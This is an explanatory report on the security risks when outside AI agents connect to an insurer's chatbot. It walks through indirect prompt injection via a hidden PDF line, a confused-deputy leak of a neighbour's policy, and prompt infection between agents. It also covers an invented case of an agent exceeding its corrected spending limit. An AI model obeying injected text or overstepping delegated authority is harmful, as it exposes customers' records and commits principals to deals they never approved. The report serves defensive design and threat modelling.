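# Security risks when untrusted outside agents connect to a company's customer-facing chatbot

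## How other companies' software agents reach a company's chatbot

A customer-facing agent is a company's chatbot that runs on a large language model and is open to the public or to business partners. Many can also take actions, such as looking up a booking, quoting a price or issuing a refund. Companies designed these chatbots for people who type, but comparison services, distributors and customers' own assistants now send software agents to ask questions, collect quotes and change orders on somebody's behalf. Software sent this way is called a connecting agent, and the person whose request it carries is the end user. The receiving company cannot vouch for the connecting agent or the text it passes on, so security engineers treat both as untrusted. This means only that the company has not verified that the sender is safe to obey, so even an honest distributor's agent can be untrusted.

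### From chatbot to agent

A language model continues a piece of text, one word or part of a word at a time. The text it is continuing is called its context. In a customer-service chatbot, the context starts with the company's standing instructions (what the company sells, what tone to take, what to refuse), followed by the conversation so far. A chatbot set up this way can only write replies.

A chatbot becomes an agent when the company gives it tools, which are functions that read data or act. The company lists the tools in the model's context, with a line on what each does and what details it needs. When a customer asks for a price, the model writes a short structured request instead of a reply, naming the quoting tool and giving the customer's details. An ordinary program around the model recognises the request, runs the function and adds the result to the context. The model then answers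 with the price or first writes a request for another tool. The insurer Allianz gives GetQuote and UpdatePolicy as example tools in *Insurance's Double-Edged Sword*. The model triggers both in the same way, by writing a short request, even though GetQuote returns a number and UpdatePolicy changes a customer's contract.

A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, which can include the company's rules, the customer's message, a document the customer attaches and the result of a database search. Developers label the parts, and training makes models give more weight to the company's rules than to a stranger's instructions, but this learned tendency can fail. A programmer can pass a customer's name to a conventional database in a separate slot, so that the database never runs it as a command, whatever characters it contains, but a language model has no such slot.

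Prompt injection is text that exploits this gap to make a model follow an attacker's instructions. Suppose a library's chatbot has been told to discuss only opening hours and loans. If a visitor tells it to ignore that limit and recite a recipe for leek soup, and it does, the injection is direct because the visitor wrote to the model himself. An injection is indirect when the text arrives inside other content. For example, a visitor might paste in a book review and ask for a summary, perhaps without knowing that the reviewer hid a line in it telling any AI reader to add the recipe. The recipe is harmless, but the same failure in a chatbot with tools can lead to an improper refund.

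### An insurer, a distributor and one quote

The example used throughout is an insurer whose chatbot answers product questions, quotes prices, looks up existing policies and opens claims. For quotes, the chatbot calls the insurer's rating engine, the program that calculates premiums. A distributor, such as a comparison website that sells several insurers' policies, runs an agent that passes its customers' requests to the insurers. The two companies have a contract, but the insurer has no control over which model the distributor uses, what instructions that model is given, or what the distributor's customers send it.

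Maria, a florist, wants to insure a six-year-old van. She types her request to the distributor's agent and attaches her old policy as a PDF. She controls what she types and which file she sends, but someone else wrote the file. The agent reads both and writes a message to the insurer's chatbot. The distributor chose the model, wrote its instructions and decided what the agent remembers from earlier sessions, so it controls this step as far as anyone can control what a language model writes.

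When the message arrives, the insurer can check a login or key to establish that it came through the distributor's account. From this point the insurer controls the systems that process the message, but it doesn't control the message's text. The chatbot's context contains the insurer's instructions, followed by a paragraph to which Maria, the old PDF and the distributor's model have all contributed. If the paragraph contains no malicious instructions, the chatbot's model enters the vehicle, age, postcode and use into the quoting tool. The rating engine then calculates a premium. It is conventional software without a language model, so persuasive text can't get a discount from it, but it will price false details as readily as true ones. The chatbot sends back the premium with the deductible and the exclusions.

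The distributor's agent again controls what Maria reads, and may quote the reply in full or cut it to a single figure. This kind of selective quoting has already caused a dispute, in that case with a consumer assistant instead of a distributor's agent. *Online Insurance Marketplace Insurify Blocks Meta's Personal AI Agent Muse* (Hemenway, 2026) reports that the American comparison site Insurify blocked Meta's agent Muse in September 2026 because, according to Insurify, it gave consumers the price but left out limits, deductibles, eligibility and disclosures.

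Direct and indirect injection are hard to tell apart in this arrangement because the insurer's model receives the same paragraph in both cases. The injection is direct if the distributor's agent is itself hostile, and indirect if a benign agent copies a hidden instruction out of Maria's PDF. If the paragraph leads the chatbot to read out a stranger's policy, the chatbot has become a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its legitimate powers for someone who lacks them.

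If Maria's own assistant takes the distributor's place, the insurer also lacks the contract it had with the distributor. *Personal AI Agents*, a white paper from IBM Consulting (Paul, Chorev and colleagues, 2026), defines such an assistant as a system that represents a consumer in the insurance market "without the insurer's control or sponsorship". This definition includes ChatGPT when someone asks it to recommend a car policy, even though it may only read public pages and never contact the insurer. The cases that matter for the insurer's chatbot are those in which the assistant starts a conversation with it.

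### Routes in

Outside agents can reach a company's chatbot through its public website without the company setting anything up. Meta launched Muse, a personal agent, at the beginning of September 2026, and OpenAI launched its own personal agents, called Dots, at the end of the month. Both products run on their own machines rather than the customer's, and each Dot has its own browser, according to *Les sites web tel qu'Amazon, Delta et JPMorgan Chase ferment leurs portes*, an article on the French site Developpez. On an ordinary website, an agent has to read the page's code and simulate clicks. An agent that can fill in a quote form this way can also type into the chat window, and the chatbot receives its messages just as it would a person's.

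The consultancy Deloitte warns insurers in *Rethinking insurance distribution in personal lines for the AI-empowered consumer* that agents can already use their websites, whether or not the insurers enable it. Hughes (2026), in *AI leap allows insurer websites to quote directly to LLMs*, reported that agents could get real quotes from websites without the customer installing an insurer's app. Both sources discuss websites in general, so how much of this traffic reaches a chatbot is unknown. The evidence on phone calls is even less clear. The technology chief of Guardian Life, an American insurer, warned that agents already call insurers (Insurance Business, *AI agents are already calling insurers, warns Guardian Life tech chief*, 2026). Raphaël Vullierme, co-founder of WaniWani, a firm that builds insurance apps for AI assistants, told Divine in *Putting the AI in Volatility* that agents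 may be phoning call centres undetected. He has a commercial interest in the idea and gave no count.

A website can also offer tools to agents directly through WebMCP, a proposed web standard that lets a page register functions with the browser. An agent can then call an "add to cart" function instead of finding the button. Cloudflare's *Give any website a WebMCP interface* describes WebMCP as an experimental feature of Chrome 146. The e-commerce company Shopify has enabled it on its standard storefronts. Shopify's *WebMCP support for Liquid and Hydrogen storefronts* explains that everything the agent does there happens in the shopper's live session. If an insurer offers a quoting tool through WebMCP, an agent can get a price without talking to the insurer's chatbot, although the chat window remains on the page.

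Business partners have long used another route, the API, a fixed interface through which one company's software calls another's. The distributor holds a key, sends named fields and gets named fields back. A field that accepts only a date leaves little room for an injection. The chatbot becomes involved when the insurer lets partners send free text and has a language model interpret it. AXA's Brazilian company has built a similar system for e-mail. According to Agência Seg News' *AXA investe em agentes de IA*, its AI agents read brokers' messages and PDF attachments, work out which product the broker wants, and turn the material into structured data for quotes and claims. The company receives hundreds of such requests a day. The senders are human brokers, but if one of them had an AI assistant write his e-mails, two agents would be in contact, and AXA might not know.

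Two open standards shape the newer connections. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. A server publishes a list of functions, and the agent's software calls them. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, connects one agent to another. A client agent sends messages and tasks to a remote agent, which can answer at once, take time to work on the task, or ask a question. In our example, the distributor's agent would be the client and the insurer's chatbot would be the remote agent. The chatbot would have an agent card, a machine-readable description of its skills, address and login requirements, for clients to read beforehand. The division is less strict in practice, because a company can put a language model behind an MCP tool that accepts free text. Vullierme, in his interview with Divine, presents MCP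 itself as the way a buyer's AI communicates with a seller's.

An A2A endpoint is the address where the insurer's chatbot accepts such tasks. The insurer knows that a visitor to the endpoint is software, which it cannot know in the chat window, and it can require a login before the first message. Unlike a form-like API, the endpoint accepts sentences, so the distributor's agent can explain that Maria's van carries flowers on weekdays and a rented sound system to weddings, and the chatbot can ask what the sound system is worth. Companies would open such an endpoint for this flexibility, which also means that almost any text can arrive through it.

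The remaining route is an app inside a general assistant. Maria talks to ChatGPT, which passes her details to the insurer's app and shows her the quote it returns. OpenAI's model handles the conversation. The insurer may supply only functions for that model to call, in which case the insurer's own chatbot is not involved.

### What existed by late 2026

Apps inside assistants are the best-documented live services. OpenAI opened ChatGPT to customer-facing insurance apps on 9 February 2026. Tuio, a Spanish insurer, offered home insurance quotes, and Insurify offered car insurance comparisons, but neither app let users buy a policy in the chat, according to Divine. Insurance Times reported that MoneySuperMarket, Go Compare, Aviva and Simply Business followed in Britain. Experian's app compares estimated rates from more than 37 American carriers, then sends users to its own site, according to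 EMARKETER's *Insurance shopping moves inside ChatGPT*. Deloitte sums up the pattern as "converse here, transact elsewhere". Some apps have since moved closer to a sale. Insurify, for example, now advertises real-time personalised quotes inside ChatGPT, though users complete the purchase on the insurer's website or through Insurify, depending on the carrier.

*Insurers race into ChatGPT while agent rules stay silent*, by Bolivar, reports that Liberty Mutual, a large American insurer, sells new policies inside ChatGPT. It cites the company's statement that the quotes come from its own rating engine, not the language model. EMARKETER's *Liberty Mutual brings auto insurance quoting to ChatGPT* gives the same account. OpenAI's model can gather the driver's details and the insurer's engine can price them without a second language model at the insurer's end that an attacker could manipulate. A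 customer can still lie about her mileage, as she could on a paper form. Plymouth Rock also offers home insurance quotes in ChatGPT. Insurance Journal's *Plymouth Rock Launches ChatGPT for Home Insurance Quotes* (2026) repeats its claim to be the first American insurer to do so, which conflicts with Bolivar's statement that Liberty Mutual was first with both car and home insurance.

Customers' use of AI tools for insurance lags behind the tools' availability. In a J.D. Power study that Bolivar cites, 29% of American car and home insurance customers had used AI for some insurance task, and 75% had never used it for quotes. A separate J.D. Power study found that only 11% of shoppers had used a chatbot while shopping for insurance. These figures cover people using AI tools and don't count agents that contact insurers by themselves.

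Insurers' policies on visiting agents changed quickly during the autumn. In a press release of 30 September, Kin (2026), an American home insurer, welcomed Muse to its website and said that some insurers and marketplaces were moving to block shopping agents. Three weeks later, in another release, Kin (2026) announced WebMCP support and called itself the first American home insurer to have it. The British firm Covertime (2026), which sells temporary car insurance, launched a ChatGPT app and WebMCP support in November. It gives agents a price range, not an exact price, and customers must complete the purchase on its site. Insurify reversed its position. In September, its spokesperson had told Hemenway that the standard behind the Muse ban applied to any agent, but had not ruled out an integration that met it. *Insurers Let AI Agents Shop for Coverage on Their Own Terms* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports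 that by 3 December Insurify and the competing marketplace The Zebra had both opened to personal agents. The same article lists Buddy, whose support for quoting, binding (putting cover into force) and payment through agents was in early access, and Lemonade, which was still preparing its launch.

Companies in other industries were more guarded, in some cases for security reasons. Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* reports that JPMorgan Chase's finance chief said in October that some agents transfer money using shared login credentials and screen scraping, and that the bank blocks these methods where it can. Amazon deliberately blocks Muse from shopping on its site. At Walmart, a partner of Meta's, human-verification checks stopped Muse unintentionally. Such checks can therefore turn away agents a company wants, and an unwanted agent that imitates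 a person well enough can presumably get past them.

Sources on conversations between different companies' agents, each with its own language model, are mostly announcements. The closest example is the Personal Agent Protocol, which Meta and Sierra, a maker of customer-service agents, are developing with Shopify, Stripe, Walmart and others. The Paypers' *Meta and Sierra develop AI agent protocol* explains that a company will be able to direct a visiting agent to its web pages, an API or MCP server, or its own agent for tasks that need conversation, such as a warranty claim. The visiting agent may start as a guest, and the customer can later let it read or change her account. According to Qazinform's *Meta joins efforts to set new standard for AI agents*, the partners had not yet published the version 0.1 specification or held design workshops when they announced the protocol, so customers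 could not yet use it.

The insurance industry has similar plans. ACORD Solutions Group's *Insurance industry is now agentic AI ready with MCP architecture* (2026) announced a common interface that lets agents carry out whole workflows, including quotes, binding and policy changes. It would suit a distributor's agent well, but it gives that agent tools and doesn't require a chatbot behind them. Subcontext, a British software firm, goes further and offers to put an insurer's own assistant inside ChatGPT and Claude, where consumers could ask about life cover, check their eligibility and get a price. COVER's *Subcontext adds ChatGPT capability for protection* presents this as the vendor's offer and names no insurer that has taken it up. Deloitte thinks that agent-to-agent distribution at scale still depends on better system architecture, shared standards and access to data. Paul and colleagues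 mention negotiation between consumers' and insurers' agents only as a possible result of early experiments elsewhere.

None of these accounts identifies an insurer whose language-model chatbot talks with a distributor's software agent as a regular service. In 2026, conversations between agents most likely happen unannounced, when a customer's AI assistant types into an insurer's chat window and the insurer mistakes it for the customer.

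## Why a connection from an outside agent widens exposure

When a person types into an insurer's chat window, the insurer is dealing with one stranger, who reads each answer before replying. An outside agent may send requests for thousands of people, hold a partner's login and pass on text its operator has never read. The chatbot is vulnerable to prompt injection in both cases, but connecting an agent changes who can attempt it, how often they can try and how much they gain if it works.

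### Hostile, honest or hijacked

A message from the distributor's agent can harm the insurer in three situations. First, somebody may have built the agent to attack or may be using a distributor's stolen key to connect. Second, a legitimate agent may relay malicious text from an end user or from a file the user attached. Third, a well-meaning owner may have lost control of the agent, because an attacker hijacked it or because it went beyond its instructions.

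At an insurance conference in Toronto, Jason James, a security officer, described a hypothetical attack in which a hostile bot poses as a commercial client and asks an insurer's gatekeeping agent to let it in (Insurance Institute, 2026). The gatekeeper has instructions to stop anything bad and at first refuses, but it gives way when the bot assures it that everything is fine. James cited no case in which this had happened.

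An agent can relay hostile text without being faulty, because its job is to pass on the customer's words. Maria might falsely claim that the insurer has already approved a discount, or her PDF might contain a hidden line that she knows nothing about. Attackers do plant such lines. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, cites a count of 506 injection attempts in 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The count includes attempts whether or not they worked, and the posts targeted any agent that read them. A distributor's agent that reads web pages or customers' files could pick up a similar line and pass it to an insurer.

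If the hidden line takes effect in the distributor's agent, an attacker has hijacked that agent. It may then write its own requests to the insurer for the attacker, using the distributor's real login. Reid and colleagues also describe a self-copying version, in which the planted instructions make each agent pass them on to the next agent it talks to. They call this prompt infection, after a 2024 paper by Lee and Tiwari.

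An agent can exceed its authority even when no attacker is involved. In an invented example from Reid and colleagues, a company lets its purchasing agent spend up to $20,000, then corrects the limit to $10,000. The agent checked the limit only at the start of a negotiation that ran for days, so it closes a deal above the new limit. Similarly, a distributor's agent could tell the insurer to start cover when Maria only wanted a price. The insurer would then have issued a policy that its customer never agreed to buy.

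Because the message can read the same in each of these situations, the insurer needs to treat everything it receives as potentially malicious in all of them. Reid and colleagues recommend the same starting point for agents that deal with unknown counterparties, however cooperative these seem. They argue that past good behaviour is weak evidence, because an agent can build trust over many small dealings and then cheat when the stakes are highest.

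The insurer can follow the rule and still accept agents. The chatbot can pass the van's age from the message to the rating engine, but it should not treat anything in the message as granting permission. For example, a statement that the sender works in the claims department should carry no more weight than the same statement from an anonymous visitor.

This rule is still necessary after the insurer has vetted the distributor. A contract and a background check can show that the distributor is a real business with something to lose, which makes a deliberate attack by that company unlikely. But they do not protect against a thief who has the distributor's key, and the check may be out of date if the distributor has since changed its model or hired a subcontractor. They also do almost nothing to establish that relayed text is safe, because the insurer has vetted neither Maria nor the author of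 her PDF.

Reid and colleagues classify connections by how far shared rules bind both sides. They place customers who have accepted a company's terms, and can be relied on to keep them, under "shared governance," and customers who have not logged in, or can't be relied on, under "open environments." Under this scheme, a distributor's connection fits partly in each category, because the contract binds the distributor but its customers come from the open internet.

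### How the chatbot becomes a confused deputy

The distributor's agent cannot read the insurer's policy database, but the chatbot can. An attacker who wants a record therefore has to trick the chatbot into using its own access to retrieve it, which is known as a confused deputy attack.

Suppose that a dishonest customer of the distributor wants to see a neighbour's policy. He asks for a van quote and attaches a PDF with a hidden note, worded to look as if it came from the insurer's claims department, that requests the neighbour's record. The text then travels as follows:

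1. The distributor's agent extracts the text of the PDF and copies it into its message as background for the quote.
2. The insurer's server checks the login, which is genuine. This check covers the distributor's account and has no bearing on the words in the message.
3. The program around the insurer's model adds the message to the context, labelled as outside input.
4. The model follows the note despite the label and writes a request to the policy lookup tool, with the neighbour's name in it.
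5. The database returns the record, because the insurer has given the chatbot's account permission to read any policy. The request shows only that the chatbot made it.
6. The model puts the record into its reply, and the distributor's agent shows the reply to the dishonest customer.

Every conventional check in this chain worked as intended. The failure came at the fourth step, where the model treated data as an instruction. This led to a leak because the chatbot had broad permissions.

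If Maria were innocent and the attacker had written her PDF, the neighbour's record would appear on Maria's screen and the attacker would gain nothing. He would do better to trigger an action that benefits him, such as changing the bank account that receives claim payments. Tools that change records are therefore the more attractive target for someone who hides text in other people's documents.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". It says that detection, training and labelling all try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not make one. Conventional software has established fixes for confused deputies, but The Record reports that they don't apply to language models. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection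 Attacks* quotes the NCSC's advice that companies reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack, and reconsider using a language model where they cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

Following that advice, the insurer would focus on the database rather than the model. If the chatbot could read only the policy of the person it was serving, the hidden note would not have exposed any record. The insurer can set that limit only if it knows whom the chatbot is serving, and a connecting agent often hides that person's identity.

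A connection can also turn a program with no language model, such as an ordinary download program inside the insurer's network, into a confused deputy. An A2A message may include a file's web address instead of the file itself, and a client may give the server an address for progress updates. Habler, Huang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging Google's A2A Protocol* that such addresses can expose the server to request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to contact a system that the attacker cannot reach directly.

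### Retries and long conversations

A person has to spend time on each injection attempt, while software can repeat attempts with little effort. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of working, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ. A determined person might make 20 attempts in an evening, for about a 2% chance of success. At ten seconds per attempt, an agent that runs one conversation at a time can make 1,000 attempts in less than three hours, for about a 63% chance. The chance reaches 95% at about 3,000 attempts.

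The 0.1% is only an illustration, and assuming that attempts are independent can make the estimated risk too high or too low. Suppose that 0.1% is an average over many possible wordings, of which one in a hundred works 10% of the time and the others never work. If an attacker picks one wording at random and sends it 1,000 times, his chance of success is only about 1%, because he has almost certainly picked one that never works. If he picks a new wording each time, his chance is again 63%. He can exceed the formula's estimate by learning from the refusals, but he will never reach 1,000 attempts if the insurer blocks his account after thirty strange requests.

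Legitimate software also repeats requests. The distributor's agent might ask for Maria's quote at four different deductibles, and ask again whenever the connection times out. Each request gives a hidden line in her PDF another chance to affect the chatbot, with no further effort by the person who wrote it. If the message requests a change to a policy, a repeat can make the change twice. Habler and colleagues list this danger for attackers who capture a valid request and send it again, but a program that retries too soon could have the same effect.

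Some abuse of retries involves no injection. James's other example at the Toronto conference was a bot that holds all his personal data and works out which answers on an insurance application get the lowest premium, though he said those answers "may or may not be true". An agent that queries the rating engine often enough will learn how the premium changes with each answer. A competitor could use the same method to reconstruct part of the insurer's price list.

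An attacker can also make repeated attempts within one conversation. Habler and colleagues explain that an A2A task may stay open for days or weeks, and that the remote agent can ask for missing information and receive it under the same task number. When the insurer's chatbot asks what Maria's sound system is worth, the answer adds more outside text to the chatbot's context. An attacking agent can use each reply to guess which rule caused a refusal and then rephrase its request, as a person could, but without getting tired. Reid and colleagues list two weaknesses of language models that would help a patient attacker: the models are sensitive to small changes in wording, and they lose track of their task as the context grows longer.

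### One login for thousands of people

All of the distributor's customers reach the insurer's server through one account. Anyone who can open the comparison website can therefore send text through a connection that the insurer reserved for a partner. Monitoring also becomes harder. A thousand unusual messages in a day would stand out if they came from a single visitor to the public chat, but they make up only 1% of the traffic from a distributor that sends 100,000. Even if the insurer notices them, it may well hesitate to block the account, because that would also cut off Maria and every other honest customer and lose the sales.

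The account usually has privileges that the public chat lacks, since a distributor would otherwise have little reason to connect. It might let the agent check an application's status, fetch documents for policies the distributor sold, or activate cover. A prompt injection that would only get an embarrassing answer from the public chatbot could then retrieve the file of anyone who bought through that distributor.

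The shared login also hides the end user. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) notes that A2A uses OAuth 2.0, a common standard for granting access without sharing passwords, to let agents authenticate each other. This can confirm that an agent belongs to the distributor. But Habler and colleagues explain that A2A gives every message from the client's side the role "user", whether it contains Maria's words, her PDF or something the distributor's model added. Maria would have to log in to see her policy on the insurer's website, but when she comes through the distributor, the insurer may have only the agent's claim that the request concerns her.

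The same gap makes incidents harder to investigate. Each organisation logs its own side of an exchange and nobody can join the records, a problem Reid and colleagues call a broken attribution chain. The insurer's log would show that the request for the neighbour's policy came from the distributor's account. Only the distributor could identify the customer behind it, provided it had kept the records and agreed to share them.

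### What happens after the first reply

The insurer's chatbot may pass work on to other agents inside the company. In an insurance example from Habler and colleagues, a claim agent finds a rental-car agent, logs in to it and delegates the job of finding a replacement vehicle. Each agent uses MCP to reach its own data, such as policy records or vehicle availability. If the claim agent copies a customer's text into the task, the rental-car agent receives that text from an agent with a valid login. Reid and colleagues describe attacks that exploit an agent's default trust in the output of the agent before it.

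Reid and colleagues also consulted companies that run customer-facing agents, including insurers. In systems with several stages, a router typically picks a specialist agent and passes it the entire original context. They point out that this leaves little room for misunderstandings between the agents. It would also deliver a hidden instruction intact. A company that gives its outer chatbot only harmless tools is therefore still exposed if that chatbot can forward text to an inner agent that issues refunds.

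Replies to the distributor can also do damage, because another machine reads them. An agent that receives another customer's policy by mistake may store it, pass it on or ask for the next one, whereas a person would see one record and might report it. An agent told to find the cheapest cover may also accept a premium of four pounds at once, though a person would probably suspect an error. Reid and colleagues stress that once data or a commitment has crossed to another organisation, the sender can't take it back alone. It needs the other side's cooperation, a contractual procedure or a court, all of which work at human speed.

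The chatbot's reply can also spread the attack. If the insurer's chatbot repeats a hidden line from Maria's PDF in its answer, the line enters the context of the distributor's agent, which also talks to other insurers. The attack then runs in the opposite direction, from the insurer's chatbot to the insurer's own business partner.

### Is an agent only another user?

A sceptic could argue that these risks aren't new, because anyone can already write to the insurer's public chatbot, paste in a poisoned document or attach a script that types 1,000 messages. If the chatbot can't withstand that, the flaw is in the chatbot. A distributor with a contract and a login might even be a safer source than an anonymous visitor, since the insurer can identify the distributor, limit its traffic and end the relationship.

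The argument is sound if the connecting agent has the same privileges and rate limits as any other visitor. If a chatbot only explains policies and gives quotes, has no access to customer records and caps every visitor at the same number of messages, an outside agent can get nothing from it that a person with a simple script could not. Companies can choose to keep their chatbots this limited. Reid and colleagues describe using narrowly restricted agents as one of two ways to operate among unknown counterparties. Their example is a retailer's chatbot that helps people choose products and that customers may connect their own agents to.

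A connection from an outside agent widens exposure when it adds something that the public chat doesn't have. Partner access to policy records adds privileges, and a message allowance sized for a whole distributor lets one dishonest customer make far more attempts to misuse the chatbot than a visitor could. Exposure may grow even when the written limits are identical. For example, if an insurer never capped quotes because no human customer would ask for 1,000, an agent can request that many.

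The sceptic's argument also assumes that the sender is responsible for the text. That is true of a member of the public who attacks the chatbot, and the insurer can block him. With a connecting agent, the hostile text may come from a document that neither Maria nor the distributor has examined. Members of the public can also paste in poisoned documents, but an agent routinely reads files and may pass on text that no person has seen.

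*A2ABreak* (2026), a security analysis of the A2A protocol, finds that A2A has a "substantially broader attack surface" than earlier ways of integrating agents. That comparison doesn't establish whether an agent connection is riskier than a public chat window. For an insurer, the answer depends on the permissions it gives the connection. If they match those of the public chat, the added risk is small and comes mostly from volume. If they include access to other people's policies, the agent can reach records that an ordinary user can't.

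### What the threat catalogues cover

In threat modelling, security specialists list the ways a system could fail before anyone has attacked it. Two catalogues of threats apply most directly to connections between agents. One is *Threat Modeling Google's A2A Protocol with the MAESTRO Framework* (Huang and Habler, 2025), published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. It sorts threats to A2A using MAESTRO's seven layers of an agent system, which run from the language model at the bottom to the community of interacting agents at the top. It lists 14 threats and rates most of them for likelihood and impact.

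The other catalogue comes from OWASP, a non-profit group best known for its lists of common flaws in web applications. Its list for AI agents, dated 2026 but released in December 2025, has ten entries, numbered ASI01 to ASI10. ASI07, insecure inter-agent communication, is the entry that directly addresses this subject. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises it as unauthenticated or unprotected messages between agents, which allow spoofing.

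Neither catalogue groups its threats by whether the sender is honest, so the situations described above fall under several entries. The closest matches are these:

| Situation at the insurer | MAESTRO analysis, with its likelihood rating | OWASP entry |
|---|---|---|
| An impostor poses as the distributor's agent | Unauthorised agent impersonation (medium) | ASI07, insecure inter-agent communication |
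| A genuine message carries hostile text | Message injection (high) | ASI01, agent goal hijack |
| An attacker has hijacked the distributor's agent | Malicious agent interaction (medium-low) | ASI01, and ASI08, cascading failures, if the attack spreads |
| An honest agent exceeds its permission | Abuse of delegated authority (no rating) | ASI03, identity and privilege abuse |

An insurer that read only the entry with "inter-agent" in its name could wrongly conclude that authentication and signed messages are enough. These would stop an impostor, but they would not stop Maria's PDF, because the real distributor's agent would sign the message with the hidden line already in it. Huang and Habler's entry on message injection has a similar limit. It covers an attacker who alters a message or its metadata, and they propose digital signatures as the first remedy. They also recommend checking and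 filtering the content, the only measures on their list that could catch text that was already hostile when the agent signed it.

The catalogues also cover attacks on either side of a connection. Of the ten A2A threats that Habler and colleagues describe, forged agent cards, fake servers and poisoned cards mainly endanger the agent that makes the connection. Replayed tasks, malformed messages and tasks with forged credentials endanger the agent that receives it, which here is the insurer's chatbot. An insurer could also face the first group of threats if its own systems automatically read a distributor's agent card.

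Threat catalogues also have gaps. OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) applies the group's earlier list of agent threats to systems with several agents. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (2025) identifies threats that the guide omits, such as the confusion that can arise when one agent works from text produced by several agents with different roles. It also identifies threats that the guide covers only in part, such as the gradual distortion of a goal as agents pass it along. For example, if the distributor's agent shortens Maria's request and drops the rented sound system, the insurer may price the wrong risk even though everyone acted in good faith.

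No catalogue can show how often these attacks happen. Huang and Habler rate the likelihood of message injection "high" but give no counts to support the rating. They published their analysis on 30 April 2025, the same month Google introduced A2A, so there was hardly any experience to draw on. Their ratings also overlap, since they rate malicious agent interaction "medium-low" even though a hijacked agent would most likely do its damage by injecting messages, which they rate "high". In a case study of shared document editing, Habler and colleagues rate the likelihood of attack as high because anyone can discover the agents and several vendors take part, which are features of the system's design rather than evidence of past attacks.

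OWASP's list has more real cases behind it, though not for ASI07. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) say in the launch announcement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, that the risks "are not theoretical", and they name an example for six of the ten entries. For ASI07 they write that spoofed messages misdirected whole clusters of agents, but they name no case. Hundreds of experts contributed to the list, which is good evidence that specialists take the risk seriously, but an insurer can't use their agreement to estimate how many attacks to expect in a year.

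Better figures may take a while to appear. Reid and colleagues found that data on real agent failures "remains scarce". Public databases record harms only once they become known, and companies that discover a failure internally have reputational reasons to keep quiet. An insurer can use the catalogues to check whether it has overlooked a type of attack, but it will have to set its priorities based on what its own chatbot can do.

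## What the connection standards check and leave unchecked

An insurer that lets a distributor's agent talk to its chatbot over A2A gets part of its protection from the standard and has to build the rest. The rules are in the A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, now at version 1.0. In November, the software company MuleSoft still built its connector for version 1.0.0, according to its *A2A Connector Release Notes* (2026). The Linux Foundation, which hosts the project, counted more than 150 supporting organisations in *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026), but the count doesn't show how many accept agents from other companies.

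A server has to follow a rule marked "must", needs a good reason to depart from one marked "should", and can ignore one marked "may". Several rules that matter to the insurer are marked only "should", and others require a check but let the company decide what the check allows.

### What the agent card proves

The distributor's agent downloads the insurer's agent card before it sends anything about Maria. The insurer publishes the card at a standard address on its website, and the agent may also find a copy in a catalogue. The card must contain the chatbot's name, a description, its network addresses, the formats it accepts and its skills. It can also list the login methods the server accepts. The name, description and most of each skill entry are free text. A guide from the Agentic AI Foundation, the Linux Foundation body that now oversees A2A, describes the sample requests in the skill entries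 as "closer to product copy than to documentation", because agents read the skills when they decide where to send work.

The card identifies the insurer to its visitors. A visiting agent should also check the certificate of the insurer's server, as a browser does. The insurer learns nothing about the visitor from either step, because A2A requires a card only from the agent that receives tasks. The distributor's agent may have a card for work it does for other companies, but the insurer could not tell from downloading that card whether a particular message came from the agent it describes.

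Version 1.0 lets the insurer sign its card. The insurer's software leaves out any existing signatures, puts the remaining fields into a fixed order with fixed spacing, and signs the resulting text with a private key. The visitor follows the same formatting steps to get identical text, fetches the matching public key and checks the signature. The check fails if anyone has changed the card since the insurer signed it.

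A valid signature proves only that the holder of a certain key signed the card. The signature can include the web address of the public key, so a forger can write his own card, sign it with his own key and link to the matching public key on his own website, and the card will pass the check. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, advises clients to verify the signature and then decide separately whether to trust the organisation behind the key.

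Many cards may never reach a signature check, because a company doesn't have to sign its card and a client only "should" verify it. *Card Signing*, from the agent-building framework AG2, explains that developers have to switch on signing and verification separately. Google Cloud's *AgentCard* describes a trimmed version of the card that lists no field for signatures or logins, so software that keeps only this version has no signature to check.

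A visitor that trusts a forged card might send Maria's details to an impostor. The forger could also remove the login requirement from the card, but that would not give access to the insurer's server if the server itself rejects clients that haven't logged in. The insurer can keep partner-only skills off the public card and put them in an extended card, which the server must show only to authenticated clients. This makes the skills harder to discover, but the server still has to check permissions whenever a client tries to use one.

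### Login and permissions

The distributor's agent obtains its credential outside A2A, perhaps when the two companies sign their contract, and sends it with every request. The insurer can choose a simple key, a password or token in the request header, OAuth 2.0, OpenID Connect, which builds on OAuth to identify a person, or mutual TLS, in which both client and server present certificates. The server must authenticate each request according to the requirements it has declared. But the card's list of login methods is optional, so a company can apparently comply with the standard and still admit everyone.

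Once the server has identified the account, the A2A Protocol specification requires it to check permissions on every operation and return only what the caller may see. The specification leaves the company to set those permissions, which it can base on the user, the organisation, a role or its own rules. If the insurer's rules let every distributor read every policy, a server that performs the required check will still give any distributor's agent any policy it requests.

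With a shared login, the caller in this rule is the distributor, so Maria's own permissions have no effect until the insurer can reliably identify her.

### The first message

Maria's request arrives as a message with one or more parts. A part can hold text, a file, the web address of a file, or structured data, and the client can add any metadata. The login has verified the distributor's account, but the client controls everything in these fields.

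A2A accepts any value in structured data, including a paragraph of prose in a field named "vehicle age". Structured data is safer than text for the insurer only if its server rejects invalid values, such as anything other than a whole number between 0 and 60 in that field.

The A2A specification's most direct instruction on hostile content is that implementations "MUST sanitize user-provided content to prevent injection attacks". This appears in the form for registering A2A's message format with IANA, which keeps the internet's official lists of such formats. The specification gives no method, and because language models don't reliably separate data from instructions, a company can't show that it has complied.

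The same form requires servers to validate the web addresses of files to prevent request forgery. It recommends limits on message size and the number of requests but does not require them.

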